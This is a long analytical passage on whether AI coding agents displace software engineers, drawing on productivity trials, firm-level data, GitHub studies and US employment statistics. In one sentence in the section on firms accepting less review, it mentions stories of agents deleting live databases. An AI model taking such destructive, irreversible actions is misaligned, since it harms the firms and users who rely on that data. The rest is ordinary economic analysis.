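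Within the first year, then, any extra demand for software at these firms didn't make up for the labour saved. Bessen could reply that the new demand may appear later or elsewhere, for example at start-ups. Raymond and Dillon say that rejected candidates may have found work at smaller employers, but also that adopting firms may have taken customers from rivals, who then hired less. Copilot was mainly a coding assistant in these years, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect of agents will be.

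### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers: deciding, executing and delivering. For the online shop that charges Norwegian customers the wrong sales tax, deciding means establishing which rate applies to which goods and whether the shop should refund past customers. Executing means editing the code. Delivering means judging whether the change is safe to release, watching what happens afterwards and answering to the tax authority if it goes wrong. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which the engineers have to build up themselves.

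AI has compressed the middle layer of software work, which is coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a developer who spent 9 per cent of her time on it could produce 10 per cent more, and one who spent 61 per cent could produce about 2.6 times as much. On this argument, the time spent on other work limits the productivity gain. That limit doesn't protect jobs by itself, because a 2.6-fold gain with an elasticity of demand of 0.5 would still remove 38 per cent of them.

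Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI is a poor substitute for people in software, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This means that when AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to people, firms raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only a quarter of a per cent. Suppose a team depends equally on both, and AI becomes ten times as effective while the number of people stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, output rises by about 26 per cent, and further improvements in AI would add almost nothing. With an elasticity of 5, output rises about fivefold. The low estimate fits their finding that AI increased the amount of code much more than the number of finished releases. However, it describes the tools in their data and may not hold for later ones.

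In research by Annie Vella, described in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), 158 professional software engineers reported a shift from creating things to verifying them. Vella calls the work of directing AI, judging its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in June that AI had left deciding what to build and delivering it largely unchanged. By July, according to Fortune, Narayanan was using a picture of two hamburgers to show an audience that those two stages, the buns, had grown while AI had shrunk the work between them.

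Judgement could become a larger share of people's work because there is more of it to do, or only because the total amount of work has shrunk. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, examined the longer trend by scoring all 19,265 tasks in O*NET on how far they consist of producing something rather than judging it. Office occupations that are heavy in producing have grown more slowly than other office occupations in every period since 2012, and the pattern did not change after 2022. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the middle layer of work, where things are produced, was shrinking before generative AI. It gives no sign that AI has sped up the trend.

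### If agents learn to specify and verify

Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons better models won't change their conclusion. AI has already compressed most of the middle layer, execution, so even perfect execution would add little. Deciding resists automation because competitors can also use AI to make any decision it can handle, so people move on to harder decisions. Software keeps getting more complex, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to that. Delivering resists automation because society can use liability law, regulation and professional norms to keep a person accountable, even if agents become reliable enough to work alone.

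The point about harder decisions holds only if people stay better than AI at making them, and Amodei denies that they will. Evidence from current agents supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in their November tests useful. But whether future agents can learn to specify and verify is an empirical question that an argument about the structure of work can't settle.

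Narayanan and Kapoor's accountability argument is partly a political prediction. Societies can keep people responsible for software, but they may not choose to, and the law seldom sets how many people a firm must employ. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. But a crane also replaces most of the labourers who would have carried the load. If one engineer can answer for the work of fifty agents, people will still be accountable for software, but most of the jobs will disappear.

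Gan assumes in his model that people keep a fixed share of the checking however good AI becomes, because firms can't fully delegate certification and legal liability. Work that consists mostly of judgement is well protected only while this assumption holds. In his illustration, people do half of the checking, and an occupation in which producing makes up 40 per cent of the tasks loses 5.7 per cent of its labour if the need for human production falls by a tenth. If AI instead took over half of the checking that people still do, the same occupation would lose about 21 per cent.

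Gan also suggests that judgement comes from practice, because junior engineers learn what good code looks like by writing bad code and finding out why it fails. If employers stop hiring beginners, the supply of experienced reviewers stays the same for some years and then falls. He hasn't been able to test this yet.

### If people who aren't engineers build the software

A second possibility is that more people make software and fewer of them are engineers. A lawyer with an agent might build a better tool for managing contracts than an engineer who knows no law. Narayanan and Kapoor "bet against" this. FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, programming languages from the 1950s to the 1970s, all raised hopes that ordinary office workers would write their own programs, but this never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacle was the skill needed to make good decisions and take responsibility for them,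 not the syntax.

They also distinguish "vibe coding", in which the user tells an agent what to build and never checks the code, from "agentic engineering", in which an engineer supervises the agent and remains responsible. In one set of logged sessions from volunteer open-source developers, vibe-coded changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. The developers chose to take part, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

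The best reply comes from a designer who commented on AI as Normal Technology and who releases small working tools without reading their code. He argues that if AI handles the syntax and people supply the judgement, the advantage goes to whoever understands the problem, who often isn't an engineer. Another reader answered that software needs separate judgement about security, scale and cost. The reader's analogy was that someone who knows all about laundry and owns a superb 3D printer still can't make a good washing machine. The designer largely agreed, saying that his method works for small, low-stakes tools but fails where errors are invisible, as with security or data that many users share. He thinks, though, that hosting companies now build much of that engineering judgement into their services, so more projects are becoming safe to build this way.

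Malo and colleagues have looked for signs that companies are building software instead of buying it. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32 per cent of respondents said their organization had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents. Yet purchased software has gained share in American investment, and installations of the commercial programs that Malo and colleagues track have grown. Customers who build their own tools must also check, host and maintain them, and pay for any failure, while a software company spreads those costs over thousands of customers.

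Developers lose work only when a home-made tool replaces one that a customer would have bought. Many home-made tools are new, because nobody would have paid for them before. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction may be "semantic", since people will spend more time getting computers to do new things whatever their job titles. This matters more for software engineers than for the unemployment rate, because the work still exists if lawyers and accountants do it.

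### If firms accept less review

Firms might also try to save money by using agents without engineers' supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that today's agents are too unreliable, and that releasing important software carelessly would threaten a company's survival. They say stories of agents deleting live databases spread because such carelessness is rare. They also admit that nobody has good data on how often firms use agents without proper supervision, so their answer still lacks evidence.

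Even careful firms may review less code as agents improve. Suppose an engineer's two-hour review costs $200 and catches a type of fault that would cost $10,000. The review pays for itself if more than one change in 50 contains such a fault. If agents improve until only one in 500 does, the firm saves money by releasing routine changes without review. Firms would keep reviewing code for payment systems and medical devices for longer, because faults there cost much more.

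Gan's model shows what happens in the meantime. Suppose automated tests can do a fifth of the checking, and reviewers have time for half of the rest, so the firm checks 60 per cent of what its agents produce. If the agents then produce twice as much and the firm hires no one, the share falls to 40 per cent. The firm can hire more reviewers, hold back the unchecked output or release it anyway, and only hiring creates jobs. If automated tests could do all the checking, the firm wouldn't have to choose.

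### What the argument implies for other office work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most other professions to be safer than software, which has few licensing rules and adopted AI unusually fast. Bessen's reasoning suggests the opposite, because software jobs may be protected by people buying much more software as it gets cheaper. He warns that occupations where demand responds less to price could lose a substantial number of jobs. A company needs only one set of audited accounts a year, for example, however cheap they become. Law and regulation may protect the auditor who signs the accounts, but they do much less to protect the clerk who prepares the figures.

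Jobs can also disappear without AI learning to do them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, that of lift operator. Telegraph operators lost their jobs because customers stopped sending telegrams. Chegg, which sold homework help, has laid off staff because students now ask AI instead.

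## Whether faster coding produces more finished software

Coding agents can displace engineers only if fewer people can deliver the same finished work. If a team writes code three times as fast but releases no more features and fixes no more faults, its employer can't safely manage with fewer engineers. Researchers first timed individual programmers on single tasks. More recently they have followed code through to release, on GitHub and inside hundreds of firms.

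### The early experiments

In an experiment published in 2023, Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161. The task was short and self-contained, which suits a coding assistant. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* checks its own estimates against later field experiments, which found a gain of about 26 per cent from Copilot's early suggestions.

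METR studied sixteen experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on major open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

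That finding of a slowdown is now out of date. Coding agents were only a few months old at the time, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them less. But the developers also misjudged their own speed, which still matters because much of the later evidence consists of developers' own estimates.

### Why METR couldn't repeat its trial

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. They took the new developers 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero change. Still, for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the 2025 estimate implies 119 minutes with AI, and the later estimate for the returning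 developers implies 82.

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because of which developers and tasks dropped out. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The first trial paid $150 an hour, and the lower rate probably put some people off too. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer did none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

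Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent, and one task that takes her twenty hours by hand and two hours with AI. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial records a 5 per cent saving, even though AI cuts her total work from 38 hours to about 19. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates probably understate the gain.

Agents also made time hard to record, since developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour large gains and estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent.

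METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people withholding tasks but make keen AI users even harder to recruit.

Surveys avoid these problems but have a worse one, because they rely on people's own estimates of their gains. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents as a whole remembered a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among a different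 set of developers.

### A two-stage example

Even an accurate measure of coding speed wouldn't show how much more software a team can finish, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a developer completes ten changes in a 40-hour week. She spends 16 hours writing code and the other 24 agreeing what to build, testing, reviewing and releasing. Each change therefore takes 1.6 hours of writing and 2.4 hours of other work.

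| | Writing per change | Other work per change | Changes a week | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 10 | |
| Writing twice as fast | 0.8 hours | 2.4 hours | 12.5 | +25% |
| Writing ten times as fast | 0.16 hours | 2.4 hours | 15.6 | +56% |
| Writing instant | 0 | 2.4 hours | 16.7 | +67% |
| Writing twice as fast, other work a third slower | 0.8 hours | 3.2 hours | 10 | 0 |

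If writing code becomes instant, her output rises by at most two thirds. In general, fully automating a share *s* of the work multiplies output by no more than 1/(1 − *s*), which is 1/0.6 here. Writing code ten times as fast already gives most of that gain, so further improvements in code generation add little. The last row shows that if AI's code is harder to check, spending a third more time on the other work cancels the benefit of writing code twice as fast.

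The example assumes that the developer can move her spare hours into the other work. In many teams, somebody else has to approve the code. If one senior engineer can approve only ten changes a week, the team still finishes ten, however quickly the others write. This review bottleneck is one reason AI as Normal Technology claims that shortening the middle of software work leaves most of the job in place.

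But if writing code took no time, the original ten changes would take 24 hours of work, so a firm that wanted no more software than before could manage with 40 per cent fewer developers. The size of any displacement therefore depends on where firms fall in this table, which researchers can measure.

### What happened at 718 firms

The most direct measurement comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. The two Harvard economists obtained records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events and 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code saved on GitHub, meetings, AI tool use and progress in Jira, where teams list their work and mark each item as done.

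Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at firms that had just adopted a tool with changes at firms that hadn't yet. This method gives the right answer if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because how long a firm takes to get through security checks, legal approval and a pilot has little to do with how fast it is growing.

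Coding assistants had small effects. Firms added 12 per cent more lines of code, made 9 per cent more commits (saved bundles of changes) and sent 5 per cent more code submissions for review, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had much clearer effects, increasing lines added by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and submissions by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton then measured finished work, mainly by counting resolved Jira items, which are marked resolved once the code is in use. They also counted completed projects and features. These counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 12 per cent. Teams might have been completing bigger items, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each item would take an engineer. The average predicted time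 didn't change.

The missing output was held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments. Reviewers also sent back a larger share of the code for changes, which suggests that the drafts were worse as well as more numerous. More reviewers would help with the volume but wouldn't make the drafts better. Some of the delay could have another cause, such as firms tightening their approval rules when they brought in agents.

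Employment did not detectably fall after firms adopted agents. The estimates rule out a decline of more than 2.9 per cent for all staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles, but only declines of more than 13.8 per cent for engineers, counted from activity on Jellyfish. A firm with 1,000 engineers could have lost 130 of them because of agents, and the study might not have detected the loss. The results fit with what Raymond and Dillon found among firms that bought Copilot, where technical hiring fell but the total number of technical workers didn't detectably change.

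Despite these limits, we can roughly estimate how many jobs are at stake. If output per engineer rose by 12 per cent and customers wanted no more software, firms could produce the same amount with 11 per cent fewer engineers. Across all 6 million coding-intensive jobs in the United States, that is about 640,000 jobs, or 0.4 per cent of employment. The true figure could be higher, because if a firm finished more work with fewer engineers, its output per engineer rose by more than its total output. At the edge of both ranges, with output up by 12 per cent and engineers down by 13.8 per cent, output per engineer would be up by 30 per cent. Both extremes are unlikely to be true at once.

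The study's main weakness for judging today's agents is its date, since agents improved a good deal between March and December 2026. Chen and Stratton released a new version on 14 November, with records up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads the new version as support for his view that companies now produce code faster than developers can read it.

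### From lines of code to releases

Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including staff who seldom used the tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 GitHub developers who did use them, and finds far larger effects on code. In both studies, though, the gains shrink at each step towards a finished product.

The study, by three economists, divides the tools into autocomplete (the early Copilot), interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and submit the result. It matches each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a non-user from the same week might have been using AI privately. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with the tools combined in the last column.

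| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Code submissions | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

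Developers who adopted interactive agents changed more than eight times as many lines of code and published 20 per cent more releases (packaged versions of software for others to use). With all the tools together, they changed 17 times as many lines and published 30 per cent more releases.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To check, the economists ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting change after developers took out a paid GitHub subscription, but showed a lasting rise of 23 per cent after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if timing caused all of that rise, most of the 109 per cent rise for interactive agents would still be a real effect.

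The averages also need care because they give each developer's percentage change equal weight, so somebody who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as somebody who goes from 20 to 40. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. Full-time professionals, whose jobs are in question, are probably more like the most active group.

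The evidence on releases is also more limited than the rest, because most developers never publish a release and are excluded from the calculation. Claude Code users released 29 per cent more software, while the estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent were close to zero. Those differences may reflect who chose each tool as much as the tools themselves.

The effects appear to be growing. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits declined and then levelled off during the summer of 2025, but it jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The study covers only people who adopted the tools by December 2025 and only public projects, so it leaves out the internal business software that many engineers work on.

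The economists derived their low estimate of how easily AI can replace human effort from the autocomplete figures. In their model, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent, about the same increase as autocomplete produced. Agents raised output more, mostly because they also group changes, describe them and prepare submissions, which are later stages of the work.

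### What counts as more software

All of these results depend on what researchers count. Lines of code are the easiest measure and the least informative. Agents tend to write longer code than people for the same purpose, and a good engineer may improve a program by deleting a thousand lines. In July, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in merged lines of code with one of its models, while the productivity gain in self-reports from the company's documentation was around fourfold. METR also urged great caution about the self-reports.

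Commits and submissions are better measures, but a developer could split the same work into more of them. The GitHub economists checked for this and found that the average commit didn't get smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, has tried to measure effort instead. It had three AI models read each of 7,524 code submissions and estimate how long the work would have taken a person, then used the middle estimate. This corrects for padding and trivial changes, but it can't show whether the work was worth doing.

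Releases and completed work items are the measures closest to what an employer pays for, but they are imperfect. A team that plans the same number of items every fortnight may finish the same number after adopting agents and use the saved time to improve quality or build small internal tools that nobody enters in Jira. Chen and Stratton's figures would not include that gain.

Some released software also finds few or no users. New iPhone apps went from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps collected in their first three months stayed flat. During 2025 the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, about a third more apps would still have passed ten ratings, so some of the extra software would have found at least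 a small audience. Total ratings may have stayed flat because many of the new apps were poor, or because users need time to find them among so many.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies have the best agents and the most practice in using them, so their own staff's results may show what other employers will see later. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents finished research tasks staff gave them without anyone stepping in. The estimated rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

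An agent that fails on more than half of its tasks can still save time if it succeeds often enough. Suppose a researcher has a task that would take her three hours. She spends 20 minutes briefing an agent and 30 minutes checking its work, and she does the task herself if the agent fails. At the March success rate, delegating would take her 189 minutes on average, longer than doing the work by hand. At the October rate it would take 147 minutes, a saving of 18 per cent. She breaks even when the agent succeeds 28 per cent of the time. Failed attempts often contain something useful, which would increase the saving, while missing a mistake would reduce it.

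Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The inference tasks are closer to what a senior software engineer does.

OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. Yet in a survey of 101 people who use agents every day, the median respondent said they would hypothetically trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents.

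The median researcher also used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, but other employers would pay much closer to it. Few software jobs cost that much, so agents used this heavily would have to replace several people to cover their cost.

Grendel1209 (2026), in the LessWrong post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads OpenAI's charts as showing that lines of code per person rose eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Human review may not explain this gap, because experiments also need scarce computing power.

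### If agents also take over review

The best objection to all this evidence is that agents are learning to review code too. The GitHub study partly supports this, since agents raised output more than autocomplete did by helping at later stages. The three economists expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of those stages.

In the two-stage example, suppose that 8 of the developer's 24 hours of other work go on review. With instant writing alone, she finishes 16.7 changes a week. If review takes no time either, every ten changes need only 16 hours of work, and she finishes 25 a week. Saving those 8 hours adds 8.3 changes a week, more than the 6.7 added by saving the first 16. A firm that wanted only the original ten changes would then need 60 per cent fewer developers. As agents take over more stages, each hour they save has a larger effect than the one before,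 so the modest gains up to early 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen if the bottleneck were removed.

However, AI review has to be good enough for people to stop checking the changes it approves. If engineers still read every change, AI review saves them time only to the extent that it catches faults early and reduces rounds of revision. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model.

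There is still little evidence that AI review removes the bottleneck. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's records, says in a headline on its website that turning on AI code review doubled its own throughput of submissions. Jellyfish sells tools for measuring the effects of AI, so it has an interest in such results. Submissions are also a poor measure of finished work, because they rose by 23 per cent at Chen and Stratton's firms without a detectable increase in finished work.

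## Whether software employment has fallen

Employment of software developers in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but more slowly than before. Employment of computer programmers has fallen, as it has on and off since about 2000. It is harder to tell how much of the slowdown AI caused.

### The official counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the latest detailed count from a survey of employers: 1,687,890 software developers and 92,230 computer programmers in May 2025. The survey leaves out the self-employed, whom the Bureau adds for its employment projections. With them included, developers held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, up 24,000 or 1.4 per cent from 2024. Developers also made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, as Lemire notes in *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026).

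The employer survey is slow to show changes in employment. The Bureau's May 2025 estimate combines six rounds of the survey, starting in November 2022, and only the last round took place after coding agents arrived in February 2025.

Developers' average pay rose 11 per cent in three years, from $132,930 in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), to $148,100 in May 2025. Average pay across all occupations rose slightly more, by 13 per cent. These averages can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners raises its average pay without giving anyone a raise.

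Programmers have fared much worse. The United States had more than 300,000 of them in 1980 and more than 700,000 at the peak of the dot-com boom, but only about half that peak by early 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which also reported a 27.5 per cent drop in the twelve-month average. A fall of similar size happened two decades before ChatGPT, when the number of programmers employed full time dropped 29 per cent, from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003, according to household survey figures in FRED's *Employed full time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Bureau's latest projections show programmer jobs falling another 7.3 per cent between 2025 and 2035, with 4,400 openings a year, according to WageDex.

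The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts 10 per cent growth in developer jobs, but this isn't evidence against Amodei, because its method assumes full employment in the final year and so rules out mass unemployment. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau says it also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

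### How Crane and Soto define a coder

Crane and Soto's study is the most careful attempt to explain the slowdown. They start with O*NET's 1-to-5 ratings of how important programming skill is to each occupation. Computer programmers score 4.75, and astronomers and physicists about 2.8. Crane and Soto count an occupation as coding if it scores at least 2.76, which includes computer scientists and web developers (2.78) but not managers of computer departments (2.75).

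Software developers would have missed the cut-off with their estimated score of 2.28. Crane and Soto raised the score to 4 by hand because developers describe their work much as programmers do. Leaving developers out of the group doesn't change the pattern of results.

Crane and Soto tracked this group's monthly employment in the household survey, adjusted to match the payroll total. Coder employment grew by about 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has kept growing since, but more slowly, at about 1 per cent a year.

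### Separating coders from their industries

A slowdown in coding jobs could reflect a slowdown in the industries that employ coders. About a third of coders work for firms that design computer systems under contract, and if those firms stop growing, so will the number of coders, regardless of AI. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how coder employment would have grown if coders' share of jobs within each industry had stayed constant.

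1. For each month, they worked out what share of all coders each industry employed.
2. They measured how fast each industry's other jobs grew, leaving out the coders.
3. They averaged those growth rates, giving more weight to industries that employ more coders. The result is the expected growth in coder employment.
4. They compared expected with actual growth, and tested whether the gap widened after November 2022.

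Suppose half of all coders work in an industry growing by 2 per cent a year and half in one growing by 4 per cent. Coder employment should grow by 3 per cent. If it grows by 1 per cent, the shortfall specific to the occupation is 2 points. If the shortfall was already half a point before ChatGPT, only 1.5 points are new.

Step 2 leaves coders out of the benchmark because their own losses would lower it. Suppose coders make up 45 per cent of an industry, as they do in computer systems design, and their number falls by 10 per cent while every other job stays. The industry then shrinks by 4.5 per cent. Compared with that figure, coders would seem to have lost only 5.5 per cent, so the estimate would leave out nearly half of their loss.

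The table gives the main results. Coding-heavy industries are those where more than 10 per cent of workers are coders.

| | All industries | Coding-heavy industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in coder jobs before ChatGPT | 4.9% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Yearly growth since | 1.0% | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Slowdown, in points | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Slowdown specific to coders, in points | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

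Slower industry growth explains 0.7 points of the 3.9-point slowdown in coder employment growth overall, and 2.7 points of the 6.2-point slowdown in coding-heavy industries. In other industries, coder employment growth slowed even though industry growth sped up, so coders' shortfall relative to their industries is larger than the slowdown. Crane and Soto summarize the overall shortfall as about 3 per cent a year.

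The same test showed no clear change after ChatGPT in the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI. With 2022 and 2023 left out, growth in those jobs slowed by about one point a year, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

Crane and Soto also checked the method against history, using census data from 1980 to 2012. The number of bank tellers hardly changed over several decades, but in the counterfactual, where tellers keep their share of banking jobs, it grows dramatically. This fits the spread of cash machines, which took over much of a teller's work. For sewing machine operators in textiles, the method attributes most of the job losses to the decline of the industry, which was losing business to imports.

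The tellers also show that the method misses jobs a technology creates by expanding an industry. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more of them, and the new branches needed tellers. The method counts the reduction in tellers per branch as an effect on the occupation, but the tellers in new branches as ordinary industry growth. If AI makes software cheaper and the software industry expands, as Bessen expects, the method will likewise attribute to AI the jobs it removes but not the jobs it creates.

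### What a three-point shortfall amounts to

The United States had about 5.8 million coders in November 2022. A shortfall of 3 per cent a year for three years means roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been, or about 0.3 per cent of the labour force. Crane and Soto say this isn't evidence that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, some of it in management or other jobs that use their coding skills. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that higher productivity created elsewhere.

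This evidence doesn't show whether firms held back on hiring because AI had made their coders more productive or because they expected it to. Hiring and dismissing people is expensive, so a firm that thinks it will need fewer engineers in two years may stop recruiting now. In that case, the slowdown could reverse if the expected gains don't arrive.

The result also depends on which jobs Crane and Soto counted as coding jobs. When they made the group about 25 per cent smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates remained negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. They see this as support for their definition, which they chose so that the group would be large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect. It is also a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure of three points.

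A more serious problem is that the household survey may understate how much the industries themselves slowed. Together, the study's estimates imply that the counterfactual for coding-heavy industries grew by about 8.5 per cent a year before ChatGPT and 5.8 per cent afterwards, a slowdown of 2.7 points. In the payroll survey, which has a far larger sample, employment in roughly the same industries grew by 3.8 per cent a year before Covid and shrank by 1 per cent a year after ChatGPT, a slowdown of 4.8 points. Some of the difference arises because the payroll figures include coders. But if other jobs in those industries slowed as sharply as the payroll survey suggests, the shortfall specific to coders is smaller than Crane and Soto estimate.

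The employer survey misses people who leave a payroll job to build software on their own, but the household survey counts freelancers and founders. Crane and Soto scale the household survey's results to the payroll total, which excludes the self-employed, but a boom in self-employed coders would still raise coders' share of all jobs. The household survey does miss side work because it classifies people by their main job, so an accountant who sells an app in the evenings is counted as an accountant. There are also few self-employed developers. The Bureau's wider count of developers exceeds the employer survey's by only about 30,000, or less than 2 per cent.

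### Rival explanations

ChatGPT can't have started the slump in software hiring, because software job postings peaked before it existed (Pallás 2026, *Good Night, and Good Luck*). Postings on the job site Indeed then fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. At least four other causes could have contributed. Crane and Soto's counterfactual adjusts for causes that affect all of an industry's workers proportionally, but not for causes that affect only coders.

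US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund projects that would earn money only years later. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* links the weak job market to the end of a decade of near-zero rates. The method removes this effect if a software company responds by slowing hiring for every kind of job, because the counterfactual then slows too. It fails if the company cuts the engineers who build new products and keeps the people who sell and support the old ones.

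**The end of pandemic over-hiring.** The Pragmatic Engineer shows that tech increased its hiring after Covid, and then cut it back, more sharply than any other industry. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, attributed part of the weakness in late 2025 to earlier overstaffing and some of the rest to more recent AI adoption, according to CIO Dive. The counterfactual also removes the effect of over-hiring, unless firms over-hired coders in particular. Crane and Soto have some evidence that they didn't, because coder employment in late 2022 had only just returned to its pre-Covid trend.

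**The tax treatment of software.** Until 2022, American companies could deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. From that year they had to spread the deduction over several years, five for work done in the United States. Suppose a company earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers. Under the old rule it had no taxable profit. Under the new one it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year, so it owed at least $168,000 in tax at the 21 per cent rate. The change raised the cost of coders relative to other staff, so the counterfactual can't remove its effect.

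Crane and Soto found only two studies of how firms responded to the tax change. One found that firms cut research spending, while the other found that they spent more on outside research and did not cut their own. Coder employment growth fell short by three percentage points a year even in industries that employ few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, so the tax change can't explain weak hiring since then.

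Offshoring would look the same as AI replacing coders when employment is compared with the counterfactual, because a firm that moves its programming to another country employs fewer American coders but the same number of American accountants. In historical tests, the method shows a loss specific to data entry workers from the 1990s, which Crane and Soto think offshoring may have caused. They leave open whether offshoring has affected coders.

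Recent job postings in India don't suggest that American software work is simply moving there. IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026) reports that postings for computer infrastructure, operations and support fell by 24 per cent over three months, while postings rose in nearly 80 per cent of occupations. But most infrastructure, operations and support jobs aren't programming jobs, and a fall in mid-2026 is weak evidence of what firms did in 2023.

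The timing of the slowdown doesn't settle whether AI caused it. On a chart, the gap between coder employment and its counterfactual doesn't widen markedly until mid-2024, which would fit firms taking time to respond to AI. But a statistical test finds a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test combines the end of the Covid disruption with a later change, but their monthly samples are too small for them to be sure.

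### What has happened since agents arrived

We can't learn much about coding agents from any of this evidence. Crane and Soto's estimate averages over everything that happened between November 2022 and about the start of 2026, when their data end. Agents still accounted for less than a tenth of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025, so for nearly all of that period, any effect of AI on coders' jobs would have come from assistants rather than agents.

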